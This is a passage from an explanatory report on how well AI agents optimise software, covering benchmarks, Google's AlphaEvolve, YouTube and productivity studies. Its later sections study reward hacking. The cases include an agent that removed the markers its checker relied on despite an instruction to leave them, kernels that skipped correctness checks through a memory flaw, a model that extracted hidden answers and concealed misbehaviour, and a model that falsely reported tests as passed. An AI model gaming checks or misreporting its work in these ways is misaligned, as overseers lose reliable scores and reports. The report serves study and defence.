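| SWE-Perf | 140 | Expert's change | Reduction in running time | 2.26% (expert 10.85%) | 3.1%, MiniMax M2.1 |
| KernelBench | 250 | PyTorch | Tasks with a kernel faster than PyTorch | under 20% | 53%, GPT-5.5, new rules |

### Where agents go wrong

Agents often change a different part of the program from the one the expert changed. Ma and colleagues divided each expert's speed-up among the functions the expert had edited, and found that over 68% of the total came from functions the agent never edited. In more than half of cases, the agent was working in the same file as the expert. The difference alone doesn't prove that the agents were looking in the wrong place, since a slow program can have several good places to improve.

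In a more direct test of the explanation, reported in GSO, Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, a written plan based on the expert's change, including the files to edit. It still solved only 5.7% of the tasks in one attempt, so that model had trouble making the change as well as finding where to make it.

Many of the changes required a language other than Python. NumPy and pandas do their most intensive computation in compiled languages such as C, which run faster but make it easier to crash the program. With ten attempts, o4-mini solved 21% of the 42 tasks whose expert change was entirely in Python, and 4% of the other 60. It did not edit the C files in 40% of the cases where the expert had. In one task it read the C code behind a slow NumPy function, then wrote a Python function to override it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, sometimes edited C code when the expert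 had needed only Python. In one such edit to an image library, it got the memory addresses wrong and the program crashed.

Agents also tended to stop at the first improvement they found. When agents in GSO could take 200 steps or more, three quarters of the runs ended before step 100. In SWE-fficiency, runs that fell short of the expert's speedup typically ended after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. Ma and colleagues describe a pandas task in which the expert made the workload 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow conversion of the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same workload 2.3 times as fast by adding a shortcut for data with no missing values.

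Some agents found better solutions than the experts did. In one GSO task, the expert added a simple check to the code that reads an image file. o4-mini rewrote that code to read only the essential information about each frame instead of decompressing the frame, so the running time grew linearly with the number of frames rather than quadratically.

These accounts describe models from 2024 and 2025. In GSO, o4-mini labeled the failures and was also one of the two models under study. The GSO team later reported that newer models explore more and are less likely to get stuck on their first idea.

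### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified has been the most widely used test of coding agents. The agent receives a problem report from one of 12 Python projects and has to change the code so that failing tests pass.

Such tests can reject a correct fix, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the report never mentions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

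Scores have continued to rise despite these faults. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, now archived, put Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September 2026 with 97.0%, or 485 problems, three more than second place. According to OpenAI's audit, at least 82 problems have faulty tests, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of those. A model can pass them without remembering the original fix, because a faulty test rejects only some of the correct solutions. But remembering the fix gives a model an advantage on these problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the last 15 percentage points reflects skill.

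Benchmarks for speed are less likely to reject correct work, because the old program already passes the tests and the new one should behave the same way. They are more likely to accept bad work. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, used an automatic detector to check recent models' attempts at GSO. It classed 30% of the attempts as reward hacking, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. Most of these hacks did not meet the 95% speed requirement, which reduced the rate of successful hacks to between 1% and 5%. A high speed requirement can therefore partly make up for weak tests, though perhaps less so as models improve. The GSO leaderboard now also shows scores with detected hacks removed.

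Training data is a problem for these benchmarks too, since the experts' changes are public. A model could meet GSO's 95% requirement by reproducing an expert's change from memory. In 2025 Shetty and colleagues argued that scores were too low for this to be a concern, which was reasonable when scores were 5% but is a weaker argument at 25%. They also note that a model cannot have copied a solution much better than the expert's, so such solutions are better evidence of skill than ones that only match the expert's.

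### Passing the tests and getting merged

Maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official version. They may reject working code because it is hard to read or likely to cause trouble later. In these benchmarks, the experts' changes had to satisfy maintainers, but the agents' changes only had to pass the tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that working code is not necessarily well made or secure.

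Ma and colleagues found that agents' changes often affected more of the program than necessary. Some replaced a library function for every program that used it, and others added caches that could go out of date. In one task, the expert made a pandas function 1.38 times as fast, while GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast with a special case for certain objects. GPT-5 mini scores 1.43 on this task, well above the expert, but Ma and colleagues present its change as an example of harder-to-maintain code. This is their own judgement from reading the code. Researchers could test it directly by showing project maintainers both changes, without saying who wrote which, and asking which ones they would merge.

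Some newer benchmarks try to include quality in the score. Snorkel AI (2026) ranks agents by their "tasteful solve rate", which was 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 21.1% for MiniMax M3. These rates are far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show how many working solutions fail on quality.

Speed benchmarks also leave out much of a maintainer's work on performance. The agent receives a slow workload and can assume that a large improvement exists, because the researchers chose tasks that have one. A maintainer first has to find out what is slow for users and whether it is worth fixing. The benchmarks time only the chosen workloads, so an agent could make other uses of the library slower without losing points. The nine libraries in SWE-fficiency are also unusually well tested, and in a project with 50 tests instead of 54,000, an agent could break far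 more without anyone noticing.

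## Results from software in use

After a program passes its tests and goes into production, it has to run for months on inputs that nobody chose, alongside other software that keeps changing. Most of the evidence on how automatically improved programs perform in production comes from the companies that built the systems that improve them. These companies decide what to publish and rarely give enough detail for anyone else to check it. Outside researchers have instead mostly measured how much more software people produce with AI tools.

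### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg, which assigns each job to a machine. A machine with no memory left cannot take another job even if half its processors are idle, so those processors go to waste. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the rule that ranks machines for each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule is

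score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule avoids machines on which a job would use up one resource much faster than the other. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, m is 0.1 and the score falls to −5.8. The rule also favors emptier machines, unlike the Best Fit rule for bin packing. A machine with 20 processors and 80 gigabytes free would score −2.2.

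AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the team tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then installed it on all its machines. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. It had been in production for more than a year when they announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. This is the best-supported of AlphaEvolve's practical results because the gain was measured in the live system, although the paper doesn't explain how or give a margin of error.

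AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini language models. It changed only the rule for cutting a large multiplication into smaller blocks, so the kernel still computes the same product. The team collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, used half of them to guide the search and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google uses the new rule in production. The saving in labour is less certain, because the paper says that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while the launch announcement says weeks.

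AlphaEvolve edited the code of the attention kernel, a central part of most language models, after a compiler had already optimised it. The kernel became 32% faster in the one configuration the team worked on, and the surrounding code became 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, but Novikov and colleagues do not report that Google put it into production.

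AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip, and Google included the change in an upcoming version after the chip's designers had checked it. However, the design software that processes the circuit at a later stage found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. They also report that it reduced write amplification in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of the data a database physically writes to the data it was asked to store, so a ratio of 5 would fall to 4. They say AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, work that used to take people months. The update gives no test conditions for any of these results, which makes them hard to assess.

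### Amdahl's law

A 23% faster kernel shortened training by only 1% because the kernel accounts for a small part of training time. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's time by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23). If that shortened training by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of the original training time (1/18.7).

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

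overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p). For this kernel, with p = 5.3%, the formula gives:

| Kernel speed-up | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| No limit | 5.3% |

Each further speed-up of the kernel also saves less time. After the first, the kernel takes 4.4% of the shorter training time, so another 23% speed-up would save 0.8% instead of 1%. To gain much more, Google would have to speed up other parts of the training. The same arithmetic applies to the benchmark results for existing software. A pandas function that runs 20 times as fast saves users very little if their programs spend 1% of their time in it.

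### Compiler rules

*Magellan*, in which AlphaEvolve writes inlining rules for the LLVM compiler, reports good test results but no deployment. After a day and a half of search, its best rule made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. The new rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, though LLVM's must also account for speed. Much of the gain comes from inlining functions with only one caller.

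On more than ten other programs that Google uses in production, the rule reduced size by 8.79% on average. Google's existing neural network for these decisions, a successor to the one that Trofin and colleagues trained, reduced it by 8.52% on the same programs. Replacing the network with the rule would therefore shrink the programs by only about another 0.3%, so the rule's readability is a better reason to switch.

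Google's May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve says that new compiler strategies reduced the storage that software needs by nearly 9%. This is probably the same result as *Magellan*'s, since the numbers match and the update's acknowledgements include several of the paper's researchers. If so, Google could have achieved much of the 9% reduction with the network it already had.

Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, from the same start, had not overtaken LLVM's rule after about a week. The search beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro continued from the older model's best rule. That figure was measured on Clang, which was also used to guide the search, so it is weak evidence about other programs.

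### Live tests at YouTube

YouTube has published results, with margins of error, from live tests of automatic changes. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that improve the neural network that ranks recommended videos. One agent proposes changes to the network's structure, its training method, or the reward it learns to predict, then trains each new version and scores it on recorded data. Once a day, the other agent picks the most promising versions for live tests on part of YouTube's traffic. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

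The paper lists nine changes, seven for one part of YouTube and two for another. Eight significantly raised the main metric for their part of the site, and six significantly raised a site-wide metric. The site-wide gains range from 0.03% to 0.08%. The local gains are 0.21% or less, except for a 1.10% gain from a new network structure. Two of the changes were meant to save computation, and together they made training eight times as fast without a significant loss on either metric.

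A gain of 0.06% can be worth a lot on a site with billions of users, and engineers' changes are usually no larger. On the site-wide metric, the agents' changes did better on average than 64% of the launches people had developed by hand in the previous six months. The agents differ more from engineers in how many experiments they run, which is around 100 a week compared with one to ten for engineers. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

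The margins of error apply to each test separately, so if the team launched the versions with the best measured results, the true gains are probably somewhat smaller than the measured ones. Wang and colleagues also don't name the metrics, so outsiders cannot tell whether viewers watched for longer, gave better answers in surveys or did something else.

### Results from customers

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), who both work at Google, collected statements from companies with early access. Some of the companies describe substantial gains:

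- Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs.
- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, improved the performance of its code editor by 15–20%.
- FM Logistic shortened routes in its warehouses by 10.4%, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

Other customers describe earlier stages of work. Kinaxis, which sells planning software, reports cutting running time by over 90%, but in early tests on benchmark data. Infineon, a chip maker, says only that its first experiments were very positive. Google chose these examples to advertise a product, so they show that the method can work outside Google but not how often it fails. A director at JetBrains says that the company's engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

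This table summarises what Google has reported about its own use:

| Change | Reported gain | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling rule | 0.7% of computing capacity | All of Google's machines, measured after rollout |
| Gemini training kernel | 1% less training time | In production |
| Attention kernel | Kernel 32% faster | Not reported |
| TPU circuit | Fewer bits | Included in an upcoming chip |
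| *Magellan*'s inlining rule | Search application 5.23% smaller than with LLVM's rule | Not reported |
| YouTube ranking | Mostly 0.21% or less | Launched after live tests |

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. On Anthropic's test of speeding up code that trains a model, its models' speed-up has risen from about 3 times to 52 times. Even so, Anthropic found in September 2026 that its development speed had not doubled in any sustained way.

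These findings are compatible. The share of merged code depends on who wrote it and doesn't measure how useful it is. The 52-fold speed-up is for a task with a clear score, which much of a company's work lacks. Amdahl's law applies to developers' work as well as to programs. Even if writing code became 52 times as fast, development as a whole would be twice as fast only if writing had taken at least 51% of the time.

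### A company that set out to double its output

Outside researchers have studied how coding assistants and agents affect programmers' output. These studies don't cover searches like AlphaEvolve's, and they count contributions instead of measuring how fast programs run. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company shared its records but had no part in the analysis.

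The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. For example, if new users went from 20 pull requests a month to 36 while the others went from 20 to 24, output would have grown by a factor of 1.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, and the estimated effect would be 1.8/1.2, or a factor of 1.5.

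By this method, the main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times. An increase of about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest is associated with accumulated use. It is less certain that accumulated use caused the rest, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, the effect is 1.22 times. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted AI, put the average at 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. Hao He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute some of the effect of growing use to changes over time. This is plausible, but the data cannot settle it because developers were not assigned the tools at random.

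The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in output. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with an estimated 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant.

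Reviewing the code became the difficult part. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The reversal rate would not reflect problems with code that works today but is hard to maintain.

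The company had conditions that favour AI tools, including no limits on their use, so the researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. In the earlier work they review, developers in controlled experiments completed isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, but experienced open-source developers in a 2025 trial were 19% slower.

### From lines of code to releases

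Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further towards the finished product. They combined public activity on GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, with internal records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. The data covered more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to be using AI in the later one were probably using it without leaving a public trace.

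The study covers tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for others to use.

| What the study counted | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
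| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

There are now about 13 times as many lines of code for each release. Even automatic completion, the simplest kind of tool, increased lines of code by 228% but commits by only 36% and releases by only 10%. As in the company study, developers chose whether to use the tools, so some of the effect may come from people who adopted them just before starting more work. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and they found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption.

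They explain the pattern by a bottleneck: AI greatly speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide when to release it. Their model measures how easily more code can replace human effort in later stages. This "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two cannot replace each other at all. In a simplified version that gives the amount of code X and human effort H equal weight,

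output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H are both 1, the output is 1. Doubling X raises the output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. Amdahl's law has the same form, but with an exponent of −1 (an elasticity of 0.5) instead of −3. With that exponent, doubling X would raise the output to 1.33, and unlimited code would raise it to 2. The estimated bottleneck in software is therefore tighter than the one Amdahl described for a program with two equally long parts. The estimate assumes that the later stages stay as they are, so the limit should change if agents take over more of the reviewing and releasing.

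### Why more code need not mean more useful software

Somebody has to check, maintain and pay to run every line of code, so a better program is often shorter, like the formula that replaces a loop or *Magellan*'s 143-line inlining rule. More pull requests can also mean more repairs. At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, so it is not clear that the new code caused the additional fixes.

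Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool grew about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. The extra work may well have been worth the money, but the number of pull requests doesn't measure its value.

Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's and Chrome's stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. They may be worse than earlier apps, or people may have no time to discover more of them, and the data fit both explanations.

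Counts of apps and downloads also miss much of what automatic improvement does best. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, such as Google's scheduling rule and training kernel. A faster program can also save money without attracting new users. Measuring those savings would require records of running costs before and after a change, which companies rarely publish.

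## Cases of high scores without real improvement

A search selects programs only by their score, so it will keep a program that scores highly without doing the intended job, just as it would keep a real improvement. This is called reward hacking, and the lookup table of sums is an example.

A search can find programs that exploit a flaw in the evaluator even if nobody intends it to. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits such a flaw and outscores every program that does the job properly. A search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of producing such a program. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. The program then ranks first and becomes a parent, so its descendants inherit the exploit. A longer search may find better programs, but it also makes a flawed evaluator less trustworthy. A language model may find an exploit in far fewer attempts than a blind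 search, because it can often read the evaluator's code or guess how it works.

### Broken programs with perfect scores

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Some concern GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by genetic programming. Its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes.

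Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort its input. They wanted a version that sorts correctly, but their tests only checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. A check of this kind might look like this:

```
def in_order(output):
    return all(output[i] <= output[i + 1]
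               for i in range(len(output) - 1))
```

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs to compare, so the function returns `True`. A correct sorting program must also return the same items it received, and a test for that would have rejected the empty list.

In another experiment, researchers stored the output they wanted in text files, and the evaluator measured how much each program's output differed from them. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers read the programs, they found that they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave a perfect score when it had nothing to compare. With the files gone, candidates that had deleted nothing also got perfect scores. Reading only one of those would not have revealed the cause, so the sudden jump in scores was a better clue.

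GenProg changes code without understanding tests, so these cases can be explained without attributing motives to it. In both, the evaluator accepted something its designers had not thought of.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company wanted kernels that do the same work as PyTorch in less time. It scored them on KernelBench's 250 tasks by correctness and speed.

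Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. They reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

Sakana also published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, which let outsiders examine them. A Twitter user found that some were bogus, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark. Within days of the announcement, Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company's statement appears in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

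*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one way a kernel can pass a correctness check without computing anything. If the evaluator runs PyTorch first, the correct answer may stay in the chip's memory. A kernel that then requests memory for its own output may receive the same piece. If the kernel does nothing more, the evaluator finds the correct answer there and records a very short running time.

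Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would be a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times.

The company later ran an improved system on KernelBench's 200 easier tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times for this run, but only 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. The paper lists nearly 90 flawed tasks, so the average on those must have been about 5 times. These averages come from a new run, so they do not directly correct the medians from February.

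Some of the tasks had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. If an evaluator allows errors of up to 0.01 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Lange and colleagues also print two kernels that they count as cheating:

- **A 51-fold speed-up on multiplication by a diagonal matrix.** Every number off the diagonal is zero, so one multiplication per output number is enough. PyTorch's reference version multiplied by all the zeros too.
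- **A 124-fold speed-up on a long sequence of operations.** One step was a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was always 1 and the earlier operations had no effect on the result. The kernel used the constant 1.

Both shortcuts give the right answer for the task as written. The diagonal kernel is a real improvement on the reference program, although any PyTorch user could get much of the gain with a small change to one line. Neither speed-up is strong evidence of skill at writing kernels, but that is a flaw in the tasks. A kernel that computes nothing and reads an old answer from memory is a much more serious failure, because it would return garbage in normal use. Sakana's corrected average excludes both kinds of gain, so it can't show how many of the original kernels were wrong.

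### A perfect score without the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false claims of tool use. When the prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and a plausible result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

The aim was an agent that no longer made up tool use. Each candidate agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points per task. It earned the first point if its log contained no made-up tool use, and the second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

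To detect invented tool use, the scaffold wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker flagged it as an imitated tool call.

In a run of 150 rounds, agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues traced the score to the second change, which removed the markers the checker looked for in the record, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model still invented tool use, but the checker could no longer detect it. A comment in the new code read "Use structured format instead of text markers", so a reader who did not know what the markers were for might have taken the change for ordinary tidying.

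Agent 96 scored 1.67, which is consistent with scores of 2, 2 and 1 on three tasks. It kept better records of tool calls and removed invented calls from the model's text, which Zhang and colleagues consider a partial solution. Agent 114 scored higher, so anyone choosing by score alone would have picked it instead.

The agents could not see the checking functions while they edited their own code. Zhang and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them, but give no figures. Hiding the functions did not prevent reward hacking in this case because the agent could still edit the markers that the functions depended on.

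### Three estimates for one model

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable a coding agent is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

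METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

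| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the time horizon below, at and above eight hours, respectively.

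METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly. Excluding the cheating attempts can overestimate the model if it cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail. In this case, excluding them also left no data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

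OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared.

### How often it happens

Case reports can prove that reward hacking happens and show how, but they can't establish how often, because people write up the striking cases and rarely count all the runs in which nothing went wrong. Measuring the rate requires many runs and a definition of reward hacking that researchers can apply to each one.

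*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) covers thousands of runs with three leading models. The agents saw only a public evaluation, while the researchers also scored the programs on held-out tasks. The public score improved without any gain on the held-out tasks in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench.

The study counts all of these as reward hacking, a definition so broad that it includes programs that merely fit the public tests too closely. By the same definition, up to 21 of the 30 contest results that Pelleriti and colleagues scored on private tests would count, although ordinary overfitting is enough to explain them. The percentages are good evidence that public scores are unreliable, but not that agents exploited the evaluator in most runs.

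The rate of false gains also rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. If each step had the same independent chance of producing a false gain, about 3%, the rate would have reached 95% after 100 steps. So some tasks are probably much harder to exploit than others, or the chance of a false gain falls as a run continues.

Narrower definitions give lower rates. Shetty and Jain's detector flagged 30% of attempts at GSO. Ganesan classified all 104 runs that the Infinity Machine's agents made on 14 problems. In 39 of them, the agent's solution scored higher than its parent. In three of those 39, the agent had plainly gamed the score, and in five others the gain came from an astronomy task whose scoring rules later turned out to be exploitable.

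One of these problems was to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of weights. An agent reduced the count from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing the other four weights into the program as constants, but the network still had five under a stricter count.

These rates come from different models, tasks and evaluators, so averaging them makes little sense. An engineer who wants to know the risk for a particular search has to measure it with that search's own evaluator.

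### Hidden tests and held-out data

The most basic protection is to run the evaluator where candidates cannot change it. If the target files had been read-only, no candidate could have deleted them. The Infinity Machine keeps its scoring code and private data outside the agents' environment and scores each solution in a separate environment. Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden data, but did not search the logs systematically for any.

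Held-out data can also reveal programs that work only on the public cases. Lange and colleagues tested their newer kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. The kernels lost some of their speed advantage on two simple operations but kept it on a more complex one. According to Ganesan, private test data and deliberate attempts to break each scoring program kept the results trustworthy, while better instructions to the agents did not.

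*EvilGenie* (2025) found less benefit from held-out tests. It took programming problems from an existing benchmark, made it easy for agents to hard-code the answers or edit the tests, and checked several ways of detecting this against human review. A language model that judged the code worked very well in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. One possible reason for the difference is that contest problems are short and hard-coded answers are easy to recognise, whereas the Infinity Machine's agents worked for up to an hour on open research problems.

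Hidden tests don't help if they share the public tests' flaw. The sorting program that returned an empty list would also have passed on a second set of lists, as long as the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The scoring rule may also be wrong in a way that no test case reveals. In one of the Infinity Machine's three fully autonomous runs, an agent wrote a score that ranked worse solutions higher. The automatic checks didn't detect the error because they tested only whether the scoring program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, which it did.

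### Independent timing

A second measurement can catch many false speed gains. It should start with fresh memory, use a different timing method and compare the program with the best available baseline. Lange and colleagues built several timing methods into robust-kbench, their replacement for KernelBench. The largest speed-up they report on this benchmark for the main calculation is about 2.5 times.

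A simple calculation can also show that a claimed speed is impossible, and KernelBench's developers recommend this check. For example, adding two arrays of a billion 32-bit numbers means reading 8 gigabytes and writing 4. A chip that moves 3 terabytes a second needs at least 4 milliseconds to move these 12 gigabytes. If a kernel appears to finish in 1 millisecond, either it has not done the work or the timer is wrong.

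Accurate timing would not have helped with the softmax task, because the kernel really was that fast. Timing also doesn't show whether the model wrote the fast code. Some models pass KernelBench by calling PyTorch's own routines, or by writing a kernel and never using it. *Kevin* therefore used strict rules to reject copies of the reference program and other known tricks, but such rules can't catch tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

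### Reading the winning program

People found the deleted files, the bogus kernels and the missing markers by reading code. An agent's own notes can also reveal gaming. In two of the four incidents Ganesan describes, the agents stated the exploit in their reports before he found it in the scores. One mentioned it when asked about risks for a reviewer, and the other wrote in its notebook that it planned to collect extra credit for a poorly defined class of results. These notes are quick to read, but notes that mention no exploit are not evidence that a program is sound.

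Having a person read the code works best for one short program at the end of a search. It would be impractical for thousands of candidates, so some developers use language models instead. Lange and colleagues had models look for three types of error in kernels before running them. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect kernels, where guessing would be right half the time. These checks can save computer time, but they are too inaccurate to replace running the kernels.

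*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested whether agents could catch false gains by reviewing their own work, for example after a suspicious jump in the score. On KernelBench, self-review lowered the rate of false gains by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, it had no consistent benefit and increased the rate in some settings.

### When one fix leads to the next exploit

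Changing the evaluator can create a new flaw. In a case collected by Lehman and colleagues, the researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first measured the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height of the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled, the foot of the pole swung high into the air. Krcah discovered by watching them that they scored nearly ten times as well without jumping.

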